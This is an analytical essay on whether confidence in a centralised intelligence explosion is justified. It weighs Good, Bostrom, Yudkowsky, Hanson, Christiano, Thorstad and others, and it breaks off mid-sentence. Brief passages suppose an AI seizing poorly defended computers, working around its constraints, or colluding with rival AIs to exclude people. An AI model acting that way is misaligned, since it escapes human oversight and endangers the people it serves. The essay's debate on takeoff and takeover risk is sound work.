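# Is near-certainty about a centralised intelligence explosion justified?

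## What the claim says and what near-certainty would require

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems speed up the development of AI so much that years of advances arrive within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself, and the successor could do the same. FOOM is the informal name for a very fast, local version, and it stuck after a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

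Some newer accounts depend less on a single machine becoming ever more intelligent and more on many AIs working at once. Training an AI model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute (processing by computer hardware) as running it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. A company that had just trained an AI able to do a researcher's job would therefore already have the hardware to run many copies of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, says that AI able to replace human research labour would probably produce decades of scientific and technological development in years or months.

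An intelligence explosion is centralised when its gains stay with one AI system, or with the one project that runs it, and that system or project ends up far ahead of everyone else. A large stock of tireless researchers would explain the explosion's speed, but not why one party should end up with the results.

### Automation, acceleration, concentration

The prediction of a centralised intelligence explosion combines three claims. The first is automation, in which AI systems take over the work of the people who develop AI. The second is acceleration, in which progress then keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or hardware. The third is concentration, in which one actor keeps the gains and becomes dominant.

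Automation could happen without runaway acceleration. AI systems might write all the code and design all the experiments but still have to wait for chips and training runs, so that progress doubles in speed and then accelerates no further. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that engineers have long used their best machines to build the next ones, and growth has stayed gradual. Acceleration could also happen without concentration if several developers automate their research within the same few months, or if the leader sells access to its system and rivals learn from it.

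For power to concentrate, one project must pull ahead of its rivals and then turn that lead into dominance. A project may be two years ahead in software and still depend on other people's chip factories and on a government that can cut off its electricity. To dominate, it needs what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals if it chooses. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) distinguishes this from a "major" strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe but may fall well short of control. An AI could do terrible damage without anyone ruling the world, so an argument that advanced AI is dangerous does not show that power will end up in one place.

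Proponents have also divided their case into separate claims. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there was a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it came, a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion. Their third claim was that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously. None of these claims is about how many actors would possess the resulting AI.

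### What counts as one actor

Suppose company A trains a model that can do AI research, runs 200,000 copies of it, and within a year is far ahead of the rest of the world. Now suppose company B, in the same country, does the same thing in the same month, and the two companies pull ahead of everyone else together.

| Unit one counts | Only A pulls ahead | A and B pull ahead together |
|---|---|---|
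| One running AI system | Not centralised: 200,000 systems share the gains | Not centralised |
| All copies of one model, acting together | Centralised | Not centralised: two groups of copies |
| One company | Centralised, if A still controls its copies | Not centralised: two companies |
| One state | Centralised, if the government controls A | Centralised, if the government controls both |

Two forecasters could agree on every event in this story and still disagree about whether it was centralised, if one counts states and the other counts companies. The one who counts states can justifiably be more confident, because there are fewer ways to be wrong.

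The most workable rule is to treat everything under one command as a single unit. Copies of an AI that follow one plan towards the same goals count as one system. A company or state programme counts as one project if a single chain of command runs it, but two competing companies don't count as one project just because they are in the same country. The same rule determines whether an outcome is unipolar, where one actor holds decisive power after advanced AI arrives, or multipolar, where several do.

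It is sometimes unclear whether a group counts as one actor. Other countries can treat the United States as a single actor, though it is made up of 330 million people. Copies of a model start out identical, but separate memories and further training could give them different goals, much as people with nearly the same genes come to want different things. Whether 200,000 copies would keep acting as one is an open empirical question, and anyone who predicts a single winning AI is assuming that they would.

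### Speed, abruptness and who gets the gains

Neither the speed nor the abruptness of AI progress determines how the gains spread, though writers often use "fast takeoff" as though it meant "one winner". CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, separates the arrival date of advanced AI from the pace of change afterwards, and lists speed and continuity as separate factors. Speed is how much progress happens per month, and continuity is whether that progress comes smoothly or in an abrupt jump. Capability that doubles every month along a smooth curve is fast without being abrupt. A single discovery that lifts a system far above its predecessor overnight, but leads to no further gains, is abrupt without starting an explosion.

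The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall described a fast takeoff shared by many parties, which Sotala (2017) recounted in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Hall reasoned that an AI improving itself competes with an entire economy that is improving the same things, so it does better to specialise in what it does best and buy the rest. Digital minds talk to one another much faster than they can talk to people, and a trading community of them could grow from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. In time the AIs might trade only among themselves. They would displace people about as thoroughly as in FOOM, but there would be no single winner.

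Control can also become centralised gradually, without an intelligence explosion. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 20%. After twenty years the faster one is about five times as large, and it may then buy its rival. Vinding argued in a later post, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, that rapid AI development could spread across a whole economy of machines that grow together, and that one set of values could become permanently locked in even under slow growth.

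### Odds and dates

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, and near-certainty means a credence of 95% or more. A credence of 80%, which most people would call confident, corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. Moving from 95% to 99% adds only four percentage points but multiplies the odds by more than five.

We can also use odds to work out how much evidence a given credence requires. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence with a combined ratio of 19 to reach 95%, and of 99 to reach 99%. Someone already at 4 to 1 needs further evidence with a combined ratio of nearly 5 to reach 95%, and of nearly 25 to reach 99%.

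Much of the evidence about AI has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for this particular claim. For example, we would expect faster programming inside an AI company before a centralised explosion, but also before a shared explosion or a speed-up that stalls after a year. Seeing it should raise a person's credence in automation, perhaps by a lot, but barely change their credence in concentration. A credence of 95% in the claim leaves 5% for all the ways it could fail combined, including scarce hardware, stolen model weights and government intervention.

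A credence also needs a date, or a plain statement that it has none. "It will happen by 2035" and "it will happen some day" are different forecasts, and the undated one is always at least as probable. A chip shortage that delays progress by ten years could make the 2035 forecast false without affecting the undated one. The undated forecast is false only if something permanently prevents the explosion, such as the collapse of civilisation or a lasting ban, or if the explosion happens and its gains spread. Such a spread may permanently rule out a centralised intelligence explosion, because if one power absorbs the others after many actors already have vastly superhuman AI, it has won by conquest or purchase, not through an intelligence explosion.

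Forecasts can also be conditional, like the one Muehlhauser and Salamon gave for what would follow human-level AI. A person can be nearly sure that an explosion would follow human-level AI but quite unsure that human-level AI will exist by any given year. Someone who quotes the conditional probability as if it were the probability of an explosion by a given year can easily sound more certain than they are.

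### The weaker claim and the stronger one

The weaker claim is that present evidence does not justify near-certainty that a centralised intelligence explosion will happen. The stronger claim is that such an event is unlikely.

The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one. Suppose someone's evidence supports a credence of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. On that evidence the weaker claim is true, because 95% confidence would require odds of 19 to 1, but the stronger claim is false, because the event is more likely than not. The stronger claim does imply the weaker one, since evidence that makes an event unlikely can't also justify 95% confidence in it.

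A sceptic defending the weaker claim only has to show a doubt of more than one in twenty about the least certain of automation, acceleration and concentration. The stronger claim requires showing that the prediction will probably fail on at least one of the three.

### Vinding's critiques and their targets

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argued for the stronger claim, which implies the weaker one. In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), as Sotala summarised it, he argued that the intelligence people care about is the ability to achieve goals, and that this ability depends on tools: habits of thought, hands, machines, language, a specialised economy. Thirty humans without the inheritance of earlier generations would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. An AI that matched one human mind would therefore match very little of what human civilisation can do. Vinding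 (2020) later used this argument in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* against the popular comparison that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. He argued that the step separating humans from chimpanzees can't be repeated because it was a step from zero to one.

An excerpt from the book, *When Machines Improve Machines*, disputes Muehlhauser and Salamon's account of the moment when machines take over the design of machines. Vinding's *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* appeared in December 2017. He compiled it because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had argued for a sudden takeoff at book length, while critics had written only essays and blog posts. He cautioned that not everyone on the list thought such a takeoff extremely unlikely; some only thought other scenarios were more likely. That is still a stronger claim than denying that a sudden takeoff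 is nearly certain.

Vinding's longest critique, from 2018, goes paragraph by paragraph through Lukas Gloor's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He objected that Gloor switched between two meanings of intelligence, cognitive skill and the power to get things done. He argued that better thinking would not much speed up the mining and shipping of materials for new hardware, and that many machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. He found the idea of a single system outgrowing the rest of the economy about as credible as a Bugatti in the Stone Age. He called a takeover of that kind "extremely unlikely" and said that Gloor's reasoning did not support a probability above about one in a thousand.

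Gloor had not claimed near-certainty. He called the arguments for an intelligence explosion speculative and held that both rapid and slower takeoffs remained plausible. He based his case on the size of the stakes, and he and Vinding disagreed about what altruists should work on first. Near the end of the critique, Vinding broke Gloor's scenario into eight steps, each conditional on the ones before, and gave them illustrative probabilities that he described as more or less random. The figures he assigned to Gloor, between 93% and 99% for each step, gave the full scenario a probability of 77%. Using 75% for each step lowered it to about 10%, and Vinding's own figures lowered it to 0.00000004.

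Even the believer's total in that exercise gives odds of only a little better than 3 to 1 in favour. Little can be concluded from this, because Vinding chose the numbers for his opponent, and the eight steps include some that a centralised explosion doesn't require, such as an AI's indifference to human welfare. His own total is just as doubtful. It amounts to odds of about 25 million to 1 against, which is near-certainty in the opposite direction, and remarks about mining and shipping can't justify that much confidence.

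Some of the support is also out of date. In 2018 Vinding could still list meaningful conversation and quick learning from a few examples among the things that computers could not do. Vinding's book also relied on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that keeps an economy running. Sotala had replied a year earlier that such knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which was fast becoming a strength of AI. DeepMind's software, for example, improved the power usage efficiency of Google's already highly tuned data centres by another 15%. Sotala still saw reason to doubt that a single AI would win, since a community of AIs might take off together.

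Other writers came closer to making only the weaker claim. Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expected a soft takeoff in which many sectors of society change together, but added that a single project going "foom" shouldn't be ruled out. Vadim Kosoy put the claim most plainly, in a reader's comment under Sotala's post. He wrote that nobody knows the laws that govern how intelligence scales, so high confidence would have to wait for either a rigorous theory or the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Kosoy still took FOOM seriously. He thought a single AI might well turn out much more intelligent than humanity as a whole, because the difficulty of communication and coordination keeps a society's abilities from growing in proportion to its population.

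## Arguments from first principles

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his essay on how a machine might represent meaning and recall information. His case for an intelligence explosion, which other writers often date to 1965, fills one paragraph. It has four steps:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
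2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors do the same in turn, and intelligence rises explosively, leaving people far behind.

Good defined his machine as so capable that the second and third steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on an unstated premise that each round of redesign brings gains about as large and as quick as the round before. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable than itself, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, yet none is ever 22% more capable than the first. An explosion therefore follows only if returns don't diminish too fast, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

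He also compared the machine with individual people, but no individual designs a modern chip or AI model alone. A machine that outperforms any individual engineer might still work more slowly than an industry of 100,000 engineers. Running many copies of the machine would close that gap if there were enough hardware.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so that gains of 10% keep producing gains of 10%. As evidence, he argued that Alan Turing's modest advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the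 easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both replies seem right. The example suggests that returns were once steep, which few sceptics deny.

Good was more confident about what would follow an ultraintelligent machine than about when one would exist. He called it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. That forecast failed, which counts against his timing but does not count against the four steps of his argument.

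### When improvement sustains itself

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is mainly about the missing premise, which Yudkowsky called the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. To show why the exact size of the return matters, he described the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

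In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one produces is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows on its own. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons that came out immediately had been enough by themselves to give the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

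Yudkowsky offered the pile as an illustration and not as evidence about AI. It shows how a small change can carry a process across a threshold, and how delays set the pace afterwards. For an AI, building a chip factory is a slow way to reinvest and rewriting software is a quick one. He sketched three outcomes:

- If k is below 1, AI fizzles. Each further gain costs far more computing than the last, and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
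- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole world economy by degrees, and no single system contributes more than a sliver of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- If k is well above 1 without waiting for new factories, the first AI to reach that point improves itself enormously before others can respond.

Yudkowsky expected the last of these. People invented farming, science and computers, he reasoned, but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains directly to add hardware and improve its algorithms, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. He also thought that the evolution of human intelligence supported this view. Unlike uranium, which does not try to avoid the rods that absorb its neutrons, a capable AI could also look for ways around whatever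 was holding it back.

This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than people have, but we can't infer from it whether k is above 1. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood well how hard it is to improve a general AI, and that nobody could calculate the threshold as Fermi had calculated his.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold more exactly. In its model, the speed of progress is a baseline rate multiplied by one factor that shrinks as the remaining problems get harder and another that grows as AI contributes more. Progress sustains itself when a small rise in capability increases AI's contribution enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the remaining problems. Progress can be very fast below this threshold, for example if a company doubles its staff and hardware every year, and it can be slow for a while just above it.

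### Bostrom's fraction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. Once the AI does most of its own design work, optimisation power should rise roughly in step with its intelligence, and the pace of further improvement then depends on recalcitrance.

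| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with every doubling | The same | Half | Growth without limit by a fixed date |
| Stays constant | Twice | The same | Exponential growth |
| Doubles with every doubling | Four times | Twice | Steady, linear growth |
| Quadruples with every doubling | Eight times | Four times | Ever slower growth |

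Bostrom's best-known calculation assumes the top row. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18. The same figures follow if human developers alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system starts by adding as much effort as they do and adds more in proportion to its intelligence. If intelligence I starts at 1, it then grows at a monthly rate of c × (1 + I) × I, where c is about 0.04. Real machines can't become infinitely intelligent, so the formula must stop holding at some point, but we can't work out that point from the formula itself.

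Bostrom took his assumption about recalcitrance from the history of computing. He supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each additional unit had become easier to add. Thorstad objected that effort had not been constant, because the semiconductor industry used far more money and people to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014. He added that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence, since they rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

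The first objection is weaker than it seems. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so with an eighteen-fold rise in effort, each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. That figure lies just below the top row of the table and well above the second. If intelligence had risen in step with transistor counts, Bostrom's conclusion would almost hold. Thorstad's case therefore rests mainly on his second objection, which depends on how one measures intelligence.

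Bostrom's fraction, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, can't settle the matter because it is true by definition. Recalcitrance is defined as the effort needed to gain a unit of intelligence, so any history of growth, fast or slow, will fit some recalcitrance curve. Bostrom's forecast came from the curve he chose. There is no agreed unit of intelligence for measuring that curve, and nobody has observed it beyond the levels AI has already reached. The fraction also leaves out who applies the optimisation power, which could come from one company or from a thousand competing ones.

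### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad's own case begins with the burden of proof. He attacks the hypothesis that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He argues that such growth is so unusual that the hypothesis starts with a low probability, which only many excellent reasons could raise. The argument is fair against that hypothesis, but the burden depends on how one describes the claim. A very low starting probability is right for the claim that machines will become infinitely intelligent in 18 months, but not for the claim that research will go much faster once machines do it.

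Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Automating research doesn't replace the easy ideas that have already been found.

Progress could still accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper. If each doubling of capability takes 40% more effort than the last but also doubles the research effort that AIs supply, and the first doubling takes twelve months, then the next takes 8.4 months and the one after about six. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into forty months. If each doubling instead takes three times the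 effort of the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Thorstad's historical examples establish that ideas get harder to find, but whether the difficulty rises fast enough to prevent acceleration has to be measured.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks has a similar gap. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and one-tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. For AI research, the slow tenth might be the wait for chips and training runs. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's curve, since a single slow step limits the overall speed. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit five years of advances into six months. Ruling that out would require showing that the slow steps take up much more than a tenth of the work, and that researchers can't find substitutes for them. Thorstad's remarks about physical limits leave a similar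 gap. Energy, materials and the size of atoms guarantee that growth ends eventually, but it might end far above the human level.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a measure on which the gains are better than linear. The two games are weak examples because their players are rated on a logarithmic scale called Elo. A lead of 400 Elo points gives the stronger player odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither Elo points nor odds of winning is the correct measure of the ability to do AI research, so the results from these games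 are little evidence of how fast that ability would grow with computing power.

More recent sceptical work raises a different kind of objection. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports formal results suggesting that a system trained on its own output, with no outside signal, gets worse instead of improving explosively. It also says current systems lack research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on. But it stresses that none of these results limits what AI can achieve through bounded self-improvement directed by people, which it says leading AI companies are arguably already doing.

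### Many small insights or a few large ones

The arguments above concern whether improvement would accelerate. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was mainly about whether one project could keep that acceleration to itself. Yudkowsky held that a few deep insights into how minds work might produce very large gains, and that a small team, or the AI it had built, could have those insights before anyone else. Once the AI was good enough to work on itself, he argued, everything else it needed would be inside the project or within its reach.

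Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the future of its field better than almost anyone and was using its own tools to improve them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

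Hanson wrote that useful tools require "thousands of small insights" as well as crucial ideas, and that those insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart had overlooked a crucial idea. He thought intelligence also depends heavily on accumulated content, the mass of particular things a mind knows. One team can't easily produce all that content, and teams that specialise in different parts of it gain by trading.

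The more insights an improvement depends on, the less each secret is worth. Suppose two projects start equal and one becomes ten times better. If the improvement came from a single idea, a rival without it is a tenth as good. If it came from a thousand ideas that each added 0.23%, a rival that has found, bought or copied 700 of them is half as good as the leader, and more money or hardware might make up the difference.

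Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It narrows when information leaks and when competitors share standards. It also narrows when competitors need inputs from one another, because some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several. He cared most about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why Engelbart had not taken over the world as human brains had. A better text editor helps a programmer write but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. He also pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs, whereas many people can use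 a good design at once.

Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with good tools. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, because an AI that rewrites its own thinking process is in a different position from an engineer with a better text editor. But recursivity explains why the work would speed up, not where it would take place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that Good's feedback loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, rather than one program rewriting itself. These components may all belong to different owners. Yudkowsky himself asked his question about k for both a single AI and a global population of AIs.

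### Weaker AI comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different reply to Yudkowsky in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that when many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. That version may be slow, expensive and unreliable, but it will be useful enough for people to invest in it. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should exist before AI that is excellent at it. By the time a system arrives that might have leapt ahead of a world without AI, slightly weaker systems will already be widespread, and they will have sped up research and used up many of the easy improvements.

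Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only by comparison. He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year, and both would be far faster than any doubling on record. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether dramatic effects would come before the decisive system or only with it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth even as it approaches a threshold. Someone watching the neutron counter at the Chicago reactor without understanding the physics would not have seen the threshold coming. He also doubted that weaker AI would transform the economy first, because regulation and habit would limit its use. He thought a few people might have an important idea before others in the market noticed it. Christiano thought people would rarely leave such a valuable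 idea unexploited until it was enough to take over the world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano put the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was better, but he considered the event only about twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result can at most about double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's. The result also concerns the pace of progress in only one field, so it is weak evidence about whether AI will make a sudden leap and even weaker evidence about whether there will be a single winner.

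Christiano's argument works well against a sudden leap in capability but less well against concentration, because it assumes that rivals have the weaker systems too. A company could keep its best models for its own research, sell older ones and draw further ahead every month while its capability grew smoothly. If capability doubled every month, a rival six months behind would have one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability, even though neither had made a sudden leap. Anyone who infers many winners from continuous progress also has to show that followers stay close to the leader.

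### A more modest explosion

Some defenders have responded to the critics by giving up the extreme scenarios. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do by enough to matter for safety. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author who posts as "cdkg" distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. They also model mathematically when strong growth could occur.

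Thorstad criticised this kind of move in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said that people who claim only that AI will keep growing, without acceleration and without machines orders of magnitude beyond humans, are making "an entirely different claim". He accused them of using the word "weak" to back away from what the hypothesis had always meant.

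Thorstad has a point about the history, since Bostrom and others did describe the stronger kind of growth. But their exaggeration doesn't make the more modest claim false, and that claim covers much of what people fear or hope for from an intelligence explosion. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year and then slowed down, the hypothesis Thorstad disputes would be false, but the world would still have changed very quickly. His objections make endless acceleration considerably less likely, but they count much less against a temporary tenfold speed-up.

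An intelligence explosion that stops at some bottleneck is easier to defend than the extreme scenario, but it makes centralisation harder to be sure of. In the extreme scenario, a project that starts a week early may end up beyond anyone's reach because its growth has no ceiling. If growth stops at a bottleneck, followers have time to reach it too. They may catch up while the leader waits for the same chips, unless it has used its lead to shut them out.

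### Whether the 2025 book needs an explosion

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued that any superhuman AI built with anything like present methods will pursue aims that nobody chose, and that everyone will die as a result. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained in her review that the book contains little about the intelligence explosion, which had been so important in Yudkowsky's earlier work. She thought the argument still needed it, because the claim that humanity gets only one try seemed to her to presuppose a sudden leap. If progress were gradual, she argued, people could study a series of weaker systems and learn from their failures.

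Max Harms, a researcher at the institute that Soares leads, replied that the book's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He argued that however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that can overpower humanity. Developers will have tested their methods only on systems that couldn't, and they won't be able to correct a mistake at that stage.

Harms is correct about the logic, because a threshold of that kind exists whether AI takes a week or twenty years to cross it. Collier's complaint still affects how confident one should be, since researchers can learn far more about the first dangerous system from the last harmless one if the two are nearly alike and separated by years of study. A fast takeoff makes the authors' conclusion more probable, but it is not one of the premises.

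The book's argument depends even less on a single winner. Two superhuman AIs from rival companies could be as deadly as one, and might make a bargain that excludes people.

### A mechanism or a probability

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom described a mechanism that could work. No law of physics or logic prevents machines from improving the process that improves machines, and the sceptical arguments don't show that the process must stall, so very low probabilities are hard to defend. Justifying a high probability requires facts that we can't learn from reasoning alone: how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much of the work is hard to speed up, and how fast rivals learn what the leader knows.

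Believers can reply that they don't need exact values. There are many routes to self-improving AI, such as better algorithms, faster hardware, more copies and better research tools. If one route stalls, researchers and their machines will try another, and they can keep trying for decades with enormous sums at stake. Only one route has to cross the threshold, and only once. Someone who reasons this way can be very confident that AI progress will some day become self-reinforcing, without saying when.

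This is the strongest argument for high confidence that reasoning alone provides, and it deserves considerable weight. It assumes that the routes don't all share one obstacle, such as a need for slow experiments, and that assumption is open to doubt. Even if it holds, the argument supports only self-sustaining acceleration. To be 95% sure of a centralised explosion, someone who was 97.5% sure of acceleration would also have to be about 97.5% sure that one project would keep the gains. Having many routes doesn't make that second condition more likely and may make it less likely, because the more ways there are to start an explosion, the more likely it is that several projects will find one at about the same time.

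## Precedents in evolution, economic history and technology

Nobody has yet seen an AI improve itself so far that its rivals couldn't catch up, so both sides of the debate look to other cases in which something became much more powerful than its predecessors. The oldest of these is the rise of humans.

### Human evolution

*Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of ours, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* had about 900, and modern humans have about 1,350. So a threefold increase in brain size, with some rewiring, separates an animal of no special importance from one that has landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that modest improvements to a mind can bring enormous gains in power. He puts little weight on brain size itself, because he thinks chimpanzees and humans differ mostly in how their brains work.

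Yudkowsky also argued that if each gain in intelligence were far harder to find than the last, each step should have taken evolution far longer. But he pointed out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the usual fossil dates, each took roughly two million years. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but thought a more careful version led to much the same conclusion.

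This is evidence about returns, but only for the range between apes and humans. It doesn't show how hard the next step is, or whether the steps that were hard for evolution will also be hard for engineers.

The usual reply is that culture and population explain much of human success. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson estimated that our ancestors grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over some two million years of hunting and gathering, doubling every quarter of a million years. Brains as large as ours existed for most of the last 300,000 years without much changing that growth rate. At an in-person debate in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that the design of the mind comes first, since it let people develop the knowledge they used to outcompete animals that had been around for millions of years longer. Hanson said that if a group of humans had better-designed brains but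 were isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them with our accumulated knowledge.

Both points seem right. Human brains made culture possible, and culture then supplied most of the power. But the argument from culture is weaker against AI than it looks, because in a few months of training a language model can absorb a large share of what people have written. An AI doesn't need 300,000 years to build up a culture, and neither do its rivals, since their developers can train them on much the same writing.

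Evolution also provides the best examples of a small group taking nearly everything. Hanson's 2008 blog post *History of Transition Inequality* noted that the first lineage of multicellular organisms, which was probably tiny, soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Later waves of people leaving Africa seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones. In each case, though, members of the winning lineage kept competing with one another, so the lineage was not a single actor. An AI transition that followed this pattern might end with AIs displacing people and then fighting among themselves.

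### Jumps in economic growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, described the history well. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry another 60-fold.

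People who expect an intelligence explosion can cite this as proof that growth has accelerated enormously before. Hanson expected another acceleration, probably caused by machines that could replace human labour, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. That forecast is uncertain because it depends on the doubling time assumed for industrial growth. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. Hanson's shorter times fit a version of his model in which industrial growth is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

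In the 1998 paper, that version gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past transition the next one resembles. Another version fitted the same 54 data points almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gave times from under three weeks to four years. The data are also poor, because nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so the early figures are mostly population estimates converted into output. By December 2000, the abstract of Hanson (2000) said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

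Hanson also used this history to argue against a single winner. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) he argued that early adopters of a new growth mode do gain an advantage, but that the advantage has shrunk with each transition. He suggested three causes:

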